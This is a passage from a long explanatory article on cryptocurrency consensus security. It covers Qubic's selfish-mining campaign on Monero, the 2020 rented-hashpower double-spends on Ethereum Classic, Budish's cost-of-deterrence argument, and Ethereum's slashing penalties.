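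Riccardo Spagni, a prominent Monero developer, argued that a pool with a real majority would have continued, taking all the rewards and driving other miners out. A six-block reorganisation doesn't require a majority, because a smaller miner who gets two or three blocks ahead by luck can sometimes keep the lead while both branches grow.

### Attributing blocks on a private network

*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) gives the fullest account of the campaign, covering about eleven weeks ending on 17 October 2025. Monero pays each block reward to a one-time address, so researchers cannot tell from the chain which pool found a block. Public records of the chain also leave out orphaned blocks, which makes the campaign harder to study.

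The researchers combined three kinds of data. They collected accepted and orphaned blocks from Monero nodes, including one they ran from late September. During the last three weeks, they also queried Qubic's pool every five seconds to see which block it was assigning its miners to extend. Two Monero volunteers, Sergei Chernykh and a user called DataHoarder, contributed blocks they had collected by watching Qubic's network traffic.

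Lee and Kim first labelled 13,000 blocks as Qubic's based on a recurring pattern in a field that miners fill with arbitrary data. The volunteers' list, which they had not yet seen, contained 12,989 of those blocks and 782 that the pattern had missed, bringing the final count to 13,782 Qubic blocks among 58,944. After each week ended, Qubic published view keys, which reveal the payments to a Monero address, so Lee and Kim could check which blocks were Qubic's.

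By this count, Qubic found 23.38% of all blocks. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week.

### Ten periods of withholding

Qubic did not announce when it was withholding blocks, so Lee and Kim inferred the timing from orphaned blocks. They looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphaned blocks in every hour, and joined stretches separated by no more than six hours. This produced ten periods, in which Qubic's average share of the mining power was 28.33%. They repeated the analysis with 80 combinations of cut-offs, and Qubic earned less than its honest share in all of them.

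When a Qubic block tied with a rival block, honest miners almost never built on Qubic's, so γ was close to zero. Qubic's blocks carried earlier timestamps than their rivals but tended to reach other nodes later. With γ at zero, basic selfish mining needs a third of the mining power to break even, and Qubic usually had less than that.

The theory therefore predicts a loss. With 28.33% of the mining power, a pool using Eyal and Sirer's strategy would get 24.56% of the accepted blocks. Lee and Kim also modelled a more cautious version, in which a pool with a three-block lead publishes all its withheld blocks as soon as an honest miner finds a block. That pool would get 23.71%. Qubic got 25.75%, more than either model predicts but less than it would have earned by mining honestly.

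The results varied considerably between periods. The last column of this table compares the blocks Qubic got with its share of the blocks Monero would produce at the normal pace.

| Period | Share of mining power | Share of accepted blocks | Blocks gained or lost against honest mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.3% | 38.0% | −8 |
| Third | 33.8% | 35.9% | +6 |
| Eighth | 26.1% | 22.9% | −262 |
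| Ninth | 34.4% | 34.4% | +6 |
| All ten | 28.3% | 25.8% | −411 |

In the first period Qubic took more than its share of the chain but still lost income, because the chain was growing more slowly than usual. Each of the two six-block gains was worth about $1,000. The eighth period lasted more than ten days and accounted for most of the loss.

Luck contributed to Qubic's better periods. With γ at zero, Qubic should win a tie only when it finds the next block itself, so the share of ties it wins should roughly match its share of the mining power. In the third period it won 60% of its ties with 34% of the power, while in the second it lost all 14 ties.

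Lee and Kim also found eleven cases in which Qubic had mined two blocks on the same parent, wasting at least one of them. Most fell between 14 and 17 August, and the researchers suspect that the pool was failing to coordinate its miners. Qubic seems to have changed its tactics during the campaign. In several early periods it usually released its blocks when its lead had shrunk to one, but during the long eighth period it often released them at a lead of two, which avoids ties.

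### Switching the strategy on and off

In intermittent selfish mining, a miner alternates between selfish and honest mining. Once withholding blocks has brought the difficulty down, the miner returns to honest mining and finds blocks more easily without having any of his own orphaned. Monero recalculates its difficulty continuously from recent blocks, so the miner profits from switching sooner than on Bitcoin.

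To measure this effect, Lee and Kim added the missing blocks back to the ten periods and recalculated the difficulty that would have followed. Qubic obtained 7,806 blocks in the gaps after the periods, whereas it would have obtained about 7,344 under the recalculated difficulty. The gain of 462 blocks slightly exceeds the 411 it lost while withholding. On that comparison, the gains from switching withholding on and off roughly offset the losses, even though Qubic's average share of mining power was well below a third.

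They base their overall verdict on a stricter standard, Qubic's share of the blocks that Monero would have produced at its normal pace throughout. By that standard, Qubic should have earned 11,505 blocks across the periods and gaps, but it got 11,045, a shortfall of 4.0%. The two comparisons differ because the recalculated difficulty leaves Qubic with about 500 fewer blocks in the gaps than the normal pace would. Neither comparison suggests a profit large enough to justify the effort.

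### Publishing the hidden blocks

Monero volunteers tried to stop Qubic from controlling when its blocks were released. Qubic's network sent block templates to its miners and collected their solutions over channels that outsiders could observe. The volunteers connected their own nodes, matched solutions to templates, and rebuilt complete Monero blocks. When they finished in time, they released the blocks to the Monero network before Qubic intended to.

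Qubic began encrypting the solutions. Its first method was weak, and the volunteers reported recovering the key, so Qubic changed methods, rotated keys and rerouted its messages. Finally, it left some transactions out of the templates until it was ready to publish, so the volunteers could not rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim note that these measures made Qubic's network more centralised. They could not establish how much the early releases had hurt Qubic, because Monero's protocol had no mechanism for coordinating nodes around those releases.

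### Monero's defences

The disruption grew worse in September, when Qubic caused an 18-block reorganisation. It voided 118 transactions, according to Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever 'reorg'*. Recipients of Monero normally wait ten blocks before treating a payment as settled, so the reorganisation reached payments they already treated as settled. CoinDesk's *Monero suffers deepest ever blockchain reorganization invalidating 118 transactions* (2025) quotes a count of 213 orphaned blocks out of 720 in the surrounding day.

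The quickest available defence was a system of checkpoints. Monero's core developers would publish the fingerprints of recent blocks through the internet's domain name system, and participating nodes would reject any branch that conflicted with them. *Monero community input needed*, an appeal for comments on the plan, says that the code had existed since 2014 but that nobody had used it this way on the live network. Most of the large honest pools would have to join voluntarily. The appeal also concedes the principled objection that nodes would temporarily follow a small group of people instead of the chain with the most work.

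*Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, by a developer using the name tevador, proposes changing how miners choose between branches. Under the proposed rule, a block that arrives more than five seconds after another at the same height adds no weight to its branch. A selfish miner who answers an honest block by releasing a hidden one therefore gains no weight from it. If his branch is at least three blocks longer, however, the longest-chain rule applies again. A miner with 48% of the mining power would earn about 64% of the rewards under this rule, compared with 88% without it. Miners could adopt the rule without changing what counts as a valid block.

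A second version would have required every user to upgrade. It splits the reward for each height equally among all miners who found a block there, including those whose losing blocks are recorded in one of the next 20 blocks. An attacker would then make no relative gain by pushing an honest block out of the chain. After the deeper reorganisations, tevador acknowledged in *Share or Perish (selfish mining mitigation)* that the three-block limit could not prevent them and that a higher limit would risk lasting splits, which is also the weakness of inertial mining. The new proposal counts smaller pieces of completed work when comparing branches.

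Others suggested letting miners work on Monero and Bitcoin at the same time, or copying ChainLocks, an extra layer of protection used by the cryptocurrency Dash (Morton, *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat*). Deshe blamed Monero's choice of hardware. Specialised mining machines are useless for anything else, so their owners suffer if the coin fails, whereas owners of general-purpose processors can switch to whoever pays most. Monero's approach lets far more people take part, but it has few miners who are tied to the coin.

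Little of this became a binding rule. Monero Project's *MoneroPulse*, the documentation for the checkpoint system, describes enforcement as optional. By default, nodes only warn their operators, and it is unclear whether enough pools ever turned enforcement on. In May 2026 the project still had no date for its next compulsory upgrade, according to Monero Project's *Deprecating Monero's Custom Transaction Unlock Time* (2026). The defences that plainly took effect needed no change to the protocol: the miners' boycott, the volunteers' monitoring, and the exchange Kraken's restrictions on Monero deposits. Kraken first suspended deposits and later required 720 confirmations, which take about a day. Qubic left of its own accord. In April 2026 it announced that it had moved its mining to Dogecoin, according to MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3*.

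### An attack paid for from outside

The campaign failed as measured by Qubic's share of the chain, but the shortfall of 460 blocks was worth only about $80,000 at the prices of the time. Rekt valued Qubic at $300 million in August, so a 0.03% rise in the token's total value would have covered the loss on paper. Qubic also had less to fear from a fall in Monero's price than a miner who saves his coins or owns specialised machines, because it sold what it mined and its miners' processors had other uses. A miner with less than a third of the mining power provably loses money by selfish mining, but that loss is little deterrent to someone whose main income comes from another coin.

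Kroll and colleagues use the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack that profits from weakening the target coin. The prices Lee and Kim report do not fit that description well, because XMR ended the eleven weeks only 1.0% lower, while QUBIC fell by 43.2%.

Publicity is a more plausible motive. DL News reported that QUBIC had risen by more than 70% in two weeks during the build-up, and Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, called the campaign "a costly advertising gimmick". Ivancheglo said it was a benevolent demonstration of the danger. An executive at the wallet company Cake Wallet pointed out that Qubic needed Monero to keep its value because it got part of its income from selling XMR. The steady price of XMR and the absence of a known double spend in August support this reading, under which the harm was limited. The September reorganisation is harder to dismiss because it reversed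 payments that had already passed the usual waiting time, whether or not anyone used it to steal.

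## Majority attacks and what it costs to deter them

Qubic needed luck to replace blocks that others had accepted, because it never held a lasting majority of Monero's mining power. A miner with a majority can be sure of eventually reversing its own payments, and it can rent the mining power instead of owning machines. In the summer of 2020, someone used rented mining power to attack Ethereum Classic, a small offshoot of Ethereum, took $5.6 million from an exchange, and attacked again within a week.

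### Twelve hours on rented machines

Owners of mining machines can offer them on NiceHash, an online marketplace where customers rent mining power and direct it at a coin of their choice. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs the theft by comparing the attacker's branch with the one it replaced. The attacker needed a large sum to begin with. According to OKEx (2020), the exchange he robbed, he opened five accounts there, deposited coins of another cryptocurrency, Zcash, and later converted them into Ethereum Classic's coin, ETC. He then proceeded as follows:

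1. Between 29 and 31 July he withdrew 807,260 ETC from the exchange to wallets of his own.
2. On the afternoon of 31 July he rented mining power and began a secret branch. In it he placed payments that moved the coins to other wallets he controlled.
3. Over the next few hours he sent the same coins back to the exchange on the public chain, in small amounts and through intermediary wallets. Once the exchange had credited them, he could sell them and withdraw the proceeds.
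4. Early on 1 August he published his branch of more than 3,500 blocks. It was the longer one, so the network adopted it and the deposits vanished.

He now had both the coins and the proceeds from selling them. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* estimates the rent at 17.5 bitcoins, assuming he rented all the hash power on offer for half a day. Bitquery's later reconstruction values the rent at about $192,000 and reports that he paid double the usual price. But he earned about 13,000 ETC in block rewards, worth about $90,000, so he recovered nearly half of the rent.

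On 6 August he attacked again, using coins left over from the first theft. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reports 4,236 replaced blocks and about $1.68 million double-spent, most of it at the exchange Bitfinex. A third attack at the end of the month replaced over 7,000 blocks, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

### Hardware with another use

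Ethereum still used proof of work in 2020, and the machines that mined it could also mine Ethereum Classic. Only a small part of this hardware was mining Ethereum Classic at any time, so an attacker could gain more computing power than its honest miners by renting a fraction of the rest. The owners had little reason to refuse, because their machines could go back to mining Ethereum if the attack ruined Ethereum Classic.

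Bitcoin Cash, an offshoot of Bitcoin, is exposed in the same way. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Double-Spend Counterattacks* that one pool with 16% of Bitcoin's mining power could have supplied more than three times Bitcoin Cash's total mining power.

Another offshoot, Bitcoin Gold, used a puzzle suited to ordinary consumer hardware so that more people could mine. In May 2018 an attacker reversed about $18 million in payments to exchanges. The developers changed the puzzle, but attackers double-spent the coin again in January 2020. Monero's choice of general-purpose processors involves the same trade-off.

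### Budish's three steps

These were small coins, but the economist Eric Budish believes they illustrate a problem with all open blockchains. In *Trust at Scale* (2025), he sets out the argument in three steps.

The first concerns how much honest mining there will be. Let N be the number of units of mining power, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to find a block, and p the reward per block. If the miners' total cost is below the reward, mining is profitable and more people join. If it is above the reward, some leave. With free entry and exit, mining therefore settles at

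Nc = p.

Next comes the attacker's calculation. He needs A times the honest mining power, where A is greater than 1, for a period of t blocks. If V is what he stands to gain, the attack is unprofitable when

AtNc > V.

Since Nc equals p, the two conditions combine into

p > V/(At).

The reward for every single block must therefore be large compared with what an attacker could gain from one attack.

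Budish works out the values of A and t for a typical case. The victims wait an hour before handing over goods or money, and the attacker spreads his payments over an hour, so he has to replace at least 12 blocks. With 51% of the total power, he would need an average of 57 block intervals to get ahead. The cheapest attack instead uses 59%, or 1.43 times the honest power, and lasts about 14 block intervals. The product At is then 20, so the reward per block must exceed 5% of the possible gain.

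At a price of $80,000 per coin, Bitcoin's subsidy of 3.125 coins is worth $250,000, which is also Budish's figure for miners' average income per block in recent years. An attack would cost 20 times that, or $5 million. Miners would receive about $13 billion a year, but the system would be safe only against thefts of less than $5 million. To deter a theft of $1 billion, the reward would have to rise to $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. Without fees, that would require a bitcoin price of $16 million. Deterring a $40 billion theft would cost as much each year as the world's economic output in 2023.

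The cost of deterring an attack grows in proportion to the sum at risk because mining power offers protection only while it is running. With encryption, by contrast, a small increase in effort can make a message vastly harder to break. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) found that mining activity grew ten-billion-fold between 2009 and 2020, but the ratio of its energy cost to the value of transactions neither rose nor fell over the decade. This fits Budish's prediction but is only weak support for it, because both quantities rise with the price of bitcoin regardless of any threat of attack.

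The argument also depends on V growing as a coin becomes more useful. Chiu and Koeppl (2018), in *Incentive Compatibility on the Blockchain*, formulated a similar "no double-spending constraint", but in a related model they held the size of the stolen payment fixed. Under that assumption, Bitcoin becomes safer as it grows because the rewards rise while the amount stolen stays the same. Budish objects that an attacker would choose the largest payments the system can carry, as the Ethereum Classic thief did by bringing millions of dollars to the exchange for the attack.

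### An attack that pays for itself

The $5 million in the example is the gross cost. Once the attacker's branch becomes the official chain, he receives $250,000 for each of the 20 blocks he mined, which recovers the full $5 million. Budish proves that the net cost is zero if the attacker mines as cheaply as everyone else, the puzzles do not become harder during the attack, and the coin keeps its price. Auer (2019), in *Beyond the doomsday economics of "proof-of-work" in cryptocurrencies*, likewise concludes that double spending is inherently profitable.

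Moroz and colleagues calculated what remains when conditions are less ideal. If renting so much power raises its price by a proportion κ, and the attack lowers the coin's price by a proportion Δ, replacing e blocks has a net cost of

(κ + Δ)ep.

If the rent rises by 20% and the coin's price falls by 5%, replacing 12 Bitcoin blocks would cost a net $750,000. In the first Ethereum Classic attack, the rent was about double the normal level, so κ was close to 1. The formula predicts that rewards would then cover about half of the rent if the coin's price held. Bitquery found a similar share.

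If κ and Δ are both zero, neither a larger reward nor a longer wait deters a majority attack. The security of a proof-of-work coin therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to obtain the mining power and on what happens to the coin after an attack.

### Machines that are good for nothing else

Nobody has carried out a majority attack of this kind on Bitcoin. One reason may be that many of its largest payments are between parties who know each other, or between wallets with the same owner. Another is that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips, called ASICs, that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would provide about 0.05% of Bitcoin's mining power, so an attacker has to acquire ASICs, which become worthless if the attack ruins bitcoin.

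The attacker now risks the full value of the machines as well as the cost of running them for a few hours. If μ is the machines' share of mining costs and r is the return their owners require per block, the machines are worth μp/r. Budish takes μ to be 0.4 and, because ASICs quickly become obsolete, assumes a yearly return of 50%, or about 0.0008% per block with compounding. With p at $250,000 per block, the machines are worth $12.5 billion, and an outsider would need at least as many again. That is 2,500 times the earlier $5 million, and Budish puts the general improvement at three to four orders of magnitude.

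| Gain to be deterred | Yearly rewards needed if the attacker risks only running costs | Yearly rewards needed if he also loses his machines |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $26 trillion | $11 billion |
| $100 billion | $263 trillion | $105 billion |

The cost still grows in proportion to the gain, but from a far lower level. For ordinary payments, it would be less than most card fees.

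Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, had developed this reply in a formal model. They found that counting lost future mining income can raise the estimated cost of an attack by a factor of 1,000. They also showed that this protection largely disappears for a small coin whose mining machines can also mine a larger one, as long as the larger coin keeps its price. This explains why attackers have hit Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold but not Bitcoin.

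Their model also implies that a high hashrate is an unreliable sign of Bitcoin's safety. After the price falls, miners keep running machines they would no longer buy, because the machines have no other use. Mining power stays high, but each machine is worth less, so its owner has less to lose by joining an attack.

Even a fall in bitcoin's price well short of a collapse would cost an attacker a lot. In Budish's example, electricity costs 60% of the mining reward, so a lasting 10% fall in the price would cut the machines' earnings after electricity by a quarter, and their value by the same proportion. The attacker would lose about $3 billion. A lasting 40% fall would make the machines worthless.

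An attack does not always cause even a modest fall in a coin's value. Budish puts the market value of Ethereum Classic at $860 million just before the first attack, $840 million before the second and $760 million before the third. Moroz and colleagues report that Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020. Bitcoin's holders might react more strongly, since many of them value it for its security, but no comparable attack on Bitcoin has tested this.

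### Betting on the fall

If the prospect of a fall in bitcoin's price deters thieves, it also gives anyone who would profit from that fall a reason to attack. An attacker could short bitcoin by selling borrowed coins or futures contracts, hoping to buy them back for less. This sabotage is called a Goldfinger attack, and it can be profitable even if the attacker steals nothing.

The opportunity for an attacker to profit by shorting bitcoin has grown with the futures market. According to Budish, outstanding bitcoin futures in April 2024 were worth about $24 billion on the main crypto exchanges and about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. When he first circulated his argument in 2018, he had found only about $160 million in regulated futures. Still, an attacker who bought $12.5 billion of machines would need a short position larger than that to come out ahead, even if bitcoin became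 worthless. It would be very difficult to build that position without moving the price, and to collect the profits from exchanges in the middle of a crash.

Bribery might be cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) puts the expected cost of an attack that replaces about a day of Bitcoin's history at no more than $310 million, though in the worst case it could reach $60 billion. In its example, the attackers also take a short position. They buy the bitcoins needed to close it, sell them, and recover them through the double spend, so they keep the income from the short sale as profit. The value of the hardware offers less protection here because a small miner, like a small validator offered a bribe, could not save the coin's price by refusing alone.

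A hostile government would not need to profit from an attack. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites Harvey's estimate that the hardware for a week-long attack would cost about $4.6 billion. Ordinary criminals could not afford that, but a large state could, and might spend it if its leaders saw a strategic benefit in disrupting Bitcoin.

Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by agreeing to ignore the attacker's branch and switch to a new puzzle that the attacker's machines cannot solve. This would make the honest miners' machines useless too. Until someone built new specialised chips, miners would have to use general-purpose hardware, and the coin would be open to the cheaper kind of attack. Slashing, under proof of stake, is meant to penalise attackers more selectively.

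### Waiting longer and hitting back

Exchanges can protect themselves by waiting longer before they credit a deposit. If Bitcoin's users waited long enough that an attacker had to replace a week of blocks, the gross cost of an attack would rise from $5 million to about $275 million under Budish's formula. Such a long wait would be of little use to anyone who wants to trade the same day, but it could work for rare, large transfers, with smaller payments settled elsewhere and only the balances recorded on the blockchain.

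For small coins the necessary delays are longer still. The first Ethereum Classic attacker paid about $192,000 to rent computing power for 12 hours. At that rate, an exchange would have had to hold his deposits for two weeks before the rent exceeded the $5.6 million he double-spent, or for about four weeks if his block rewards are subtracted from the rent. An attacker could easily evade a rule that delayed only large deposits by splitting his into small ones, as this one did. After attackers replaced about 15 blocks of Bitcoin Gold in January 2020, the exchange Binance raised the number of blocks it waits for from 12 to 20, which stops a repeat of the same attack but not a slightly longer one.

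Moroz and colleagues suggest that the victim could counterattack. An exchange that loses a deposit could rent mining power and extend the original branch until it is the longer one again, which would recover the money. The attacker could respond in kind, and the contest would continue until one side gave up. They proved that under certain conditions the threat of a counterattack is enough to prevent any attack.

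Suppose the disputed coins are worth $10,000, every attack or counterattack costs $5,500, and each one lowers the coins' value by $1,000. Giving up would also do more than $1,000 of damage to the exchange's reputation. After two attacks and two counterattacks the coins are worth $6,000, so a third attack would earn the attacker $500 if the exchange then gave up. But the exchange would counterattack, because spending $5,500 to recover coins now worth $5,000 loses only $500, which is less than the damage from giving up. The coins would then be worth $4,000, and the attacker would have no reason to continue. Foreseeing this, the attacker never launches the third attack. The same reasoning rules out the second attack and then the first.

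The result depends on the exchange having more to lose than the attacker and being able to rent the same mining power at the same price. Budish points out that every large recipient of payments would have to be ready to mount a majority attack at any time. The Ethereum Classic attacker may have rented all the power on offer, at record prices. The attacker could still spend the stolen coins five days later, so nobody had reversed the theft. CoinDesk reported that OKEx reimbursed its customers and considered dropping the coin.

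Moroz and colleagues found apparent counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold in February 2020, among eight reorganisations involving about $120,000. This suggests that some victims can fight back. But in the model the threat of a counterattack prevents the first attack, and it evidently did not do so here.

Bitcoin has no rental market for mining power that is large enough, so a victim would need help from the big pools. In May 2019 a hacker stole $40 million in bitcoin from Binance, and its chief executive considered asking pools to reverse the theft but dropped the idea. If the pools had agreed, a few pool managers would have decided which payments stood.

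### Guards without police

An attacker also has to consider arrest. Budish compares a proof-of-work blockchain with a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door and would need enough of them at all times to defeat any gang that might turn up. A real bank employs a few guards and can call the police, and a robber who gets away may still go to prison. The same police protect thousands of other banks, and the prospect of prison deters many robberies. Much of the cost of legal protection is therefore fixed, so the cost per transaction falls as the number of transactions grows.

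Budish makes a rough comparison between the cost of securing transactions through the law and through mining. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, and its financial industry adds about $800 billion of value. Even if all of this counted as the cost of securing transactions, it would be around 0.1% of the industry's transaction volume. In his model, a blockchain that relies on mining alone must spend 30% of its volume on security if the wait is one hour and an attacker can steal an hour's worth of average payments. With a one-day wait, the figure is 3.3%. The comparison leaves out the value that an attacker's specialised machines might lose after an attack. Including that loss would reduce the 30% to about 0.01%, so the case for relying on the law is strongest where the loss is doubtful.

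Legal risk probably deters some attackers. Someone who steals from an exchange usually needs accounts there, and Bitquery noted that victims of the second attack could use Bitquery's list of transactions to identify the account holder. Anyone who shorted billions of dollars of bitcoin futures just before a crash would also attract attention. But the police first have to identify the attacker, and they can do little about a foreign government. Budish's main objection is that Nakamoto designed Bitcoin to work without such help, and that if courts protect the large sums, it is unclear what mining adds. People who trade on black markets can't take a thief to court, so Budish expects them to be the most willing to pay for security through mining. Deterring a possible theft of $10 million this way would cost about $250 per transaction, which is still modest compared with the cost of moving large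 amounts of cash.

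## Ethereum staking: penalties for provable cheating

Ethereum has relied on slashing since September 2022, when an upgrade called the merge replaced its proof of work with proof of stake. Its validators stake ether (ETH), the network's coin, and lose some or all of it if they sign contradictory votes.

The penalty addresses the nothing-at-stake problem, a weakness of early proof-of-stake designs. Suppose the chain splits, one branch has a 90% chance of winning, and whoever supports the winning branch earns one coin. A miner who moves a tenth of his machines to the weaker branch lowers his expected income from 0.9 to 0.82 coins, because those machines stop working on the stronger one. A validator only has to produce signatures, which take almost no computation, so she can sign both branches and earn the coin whichever one wins. If every validator does this, the votes no longer determine which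 branch wins, and an attacker with little stake can get the chain to adopt a branch that reverses his own payments.

### Casper and the overlapping third

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a voting system that runs on top of an existing chain and makes double signing expensive. Every hundredth block is a checkpoint, and a checkpoint's height is its position in the sequence of checkpoints. (Ethereum now has one checkpoint per epoch, which lasts about 6.4 minutes.) Each vote names two checkpoints on the same branch, an earlier source and a later target. When validators with at least two thirds of the deposited coins vote for the same source and target, they create a link between them. The chain's first block is justified from the start, and any other checkpoint is justified if a link leads to it from a justified checkpoint. A justified checkpoint becomes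 final once a link leads from it to the next checkpoint on its branch.

Validators must obey two rules:

- A validator must not cast two different votes whose targets have the same height.
- A validator must not cast a vote that surrounds another of her votes, with an earlier source and a later target.

Two signed votes are enough to prove a violation, and anyone can submit them. In the 2017 design, the offender loses their whole deposit, and whoever submitted the evidence receives a small finder's fee.

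These rules guarantee that if two conflicting checkpoints ever become final, validators with at least a third of the stake have provably broken a rule. Any two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least one third, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Suppose checkpoint A is final at height 5, with a link to its successor at height 6, and a conflicting checkpoint B is final at height 8 on another branch. If any link on B's branch had a target at height 5 or 6, the shared third would have voted for two targets at the same height and broken the first rule. If no link did, one of the links leading to B must jump over both heights, for instance from 4 to 7. But a vote from 4 to 7 surrounds a vote from 5 to 6, so the validators who cast both, who again hold at least a third of the stake, broke the second rule. If A and B have the same height, the validators who voted for both broke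 the first rule.

Older voting protocols already prevented conflicting decisions as long as fewer than a third of the participants were faulty. Casper also identifies the culprits if that limit is breached, a property that Buterin and Griffith call accountable safety. They also proved that validators with two thirds of the stake can always finalise a new checkpoint without breaking a rule, whatever happened before. Without that guarantee, honest validators might have to sacrifice their deposits to get the chain moving. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes a fuller protocol for Ethereum, reports that other researchers checked the proofs of both properties by computer.

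### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

Ethereum raises the penalty for an offence when more validators offend at about the same time. Destroying the whole deposit for any offence would ruin honest operators who accidentally run two copies of their software. Such accidents usually involve few validators, whereas finalising conflicting checkpoints takes at least a third of the stake.

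Under the rules in Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a 2025 upgrade, a validator who is caught pays in three ways:

1. As soon as a block includes the evidence, she loses 1/4,096 of her balance. For a validator with the minimum stake of 32 ETH, this is about 0.008 ETH.
2. The protocol removes her from the set of validators but keeps her coins locked for about 36 days, during which it charges her for every vote she misses. By the formula in eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's handbook on Ethereum, this comes to about 0.05 ETH at the present level of staking.
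3. Halfway through, on day 18, she pays a correlation penalty.

If B is her balance, S is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after her own slashing, and T is all the active stake, the correlation penalty is

min(B, 3SB/T).

The share of her balance that she loses is therefore three times the share of the stake slashed, up to a maximum of everything. At the end of September 2026, validators had 43.8 million ETH at stake, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). With that total, the penalty works out as follows:

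| Share of all stake slashed | Correlation penalty for a validator with 32 ETH | Total for all offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 ETH | 13,140 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH | 1.3 million ETH |
| One third | 32 ETH | 14.6 million ETH |

A single company can account for 1% of all staked ETH. Harrison (2026) reported in *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* that the wallet provider MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators with 523,000 ETH, worth $1.4 billion, in October 2026 after a security incident. If a thief or a faulty update had made all of them sign conflicting votes, the correlation penalty would have been about 18,700 ETH, or $50 million, which is less than 4% of the stake involved.

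The immediate penalty rose from 0.25 ETH to 0.5 and then to 1 ETH in successive upgrades before Electra cut it sharply to its present level, according to Rated Network's *Slashing on Ethereum*. Electra also raised the maximum balance of one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so that large operators could merge many small validators. A merged validator of the maximum size now immediately loses 0.5 ETH for a single mistake, instead of the 64 ETH it would have lost under the old rule. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, a study written to prepare for the change, argued that unnecessarily high penalties would discourage operators from merging, and that penalties need to be severe only for attacks involving a third of the stake or more.

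The formula depends on the number of offenders, regardless of why they offended. If a third of the stake ran the same faulty software and it signed conflicting votes, even honest operators running it would lose their entire stake. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, describes this as a strong incentive to spread validators across different software.

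### Who has lost stake

Most slashings so far have been accidents. Rated Network's *Slashings*, a running count, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, the largest of which involved 77. The validators together lost about 0.001% of the ETH staked. The exchange Kraken accounts for 108 of them and the Swiss company Bitcoin Suisse for 99. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243, only one of which was slashed in the latest two years of the count. Solo stakers account for 227, including 62 in those two years.

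Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing but one came from an operator running the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps as a misguided safeguard against downtime. The exception was a validator who attacked a service that delivers blocks to validators.

The largest recent incident followed this pattern. On 10 September 2025, the staking company Ankr had 39 validators slashed within minutes. They ran on SSV, a system that divides each validator's work among several operators so that the validator keeps working if one operator fails. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) found that Ankr had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance. Under the current formula, the correlation penalty for 39 validators with 32 ETH each is only about 0.003 ETH per validator.

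So far, the protocol has reliably detected double signing and carried out small penalties. These cases provide little evidence of deterrence, because the penalised operators were not trying to cheat. The protocol's ability to punish a group of validators large enough to interfere with their own punishment is also untested. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) points out that identifying the guilty validators does not ensure that they lose their stake, even if the evidence appears before they withdraw.

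### When the protocol can punish only the guilty

Budish's objection to proof of work, that an attacker pays only the running cost of his resources, also applies to proof of stake if the attacker goes unpunished. A validator's main running cost is the return that the locked coins could have earned elsewhere. At the 2.63% annual yield EconoTimes reports for Ethereum, tying up a third of the stake for a day costs about 1,050 ETH, which ordinary staking rewards pay back. Slashing that stake would cost the attacker 14.6 million ETH. The system's security therefore depends on whether the protocol can carry out the penalty.

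*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out the conditions under which a protocol can punish an attacker without harming everyone else. It considers attacks that make honest users accept conflicting ledgers. A collapse of the coin's price does not qualify as punishment, since it also hurts honest holders. The paper calls a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if every such attack leads to a punishment that falls only on the attacker.

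No protocol can achieve this if honest participants are free to go offline without notice and the attacker controls half of the resources. Suppose two groups, X and Y, have equal resources. X cuts itself off from Y and builds its own ledger, exactly as honest participants would if Y had gone offline. Y meanwhile builds another. When X later reveals its ledger, a newcomer sees two histories, each of which looks like the work of honest participants who heard nothing from the other group. Any rule that punished X would also punish Y if the roles were reversed. The result applies to Bitcoin and every other protocol, including proof-of-stake protocols, whose chain continues to grow however few participants are active.

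An unreliable network causes a different problem. Suppose all honest validators stay online, but messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. An attacker controls a third of the stake, and two honest groups, X and Z, hold a third each and cannot communicate with each other. The attacker sends conflicting messages to X and Z. Each group hears from two thirds of the stake, including its own, and has to continue because the silent third may have crashed. The two groups finalise conflicting transactions. By the time they can communicate, the attacker has withdrawn and sold his stake, so even a fall in the coin's price doesn't hurt him.

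Budish and colleagues proved that targeted punishment is possible if all honest validators stay online, message delays have a known limit, and the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. They identified three requirements:

1. Every case of conflicting ledgers must leave evidence that identifies at least some of the culprits.
2. All honest validators must receive this evidence before the culprits can cash out.
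3. The honest validators must then agree on a corrected ledger from which the culprits' stake is missing.

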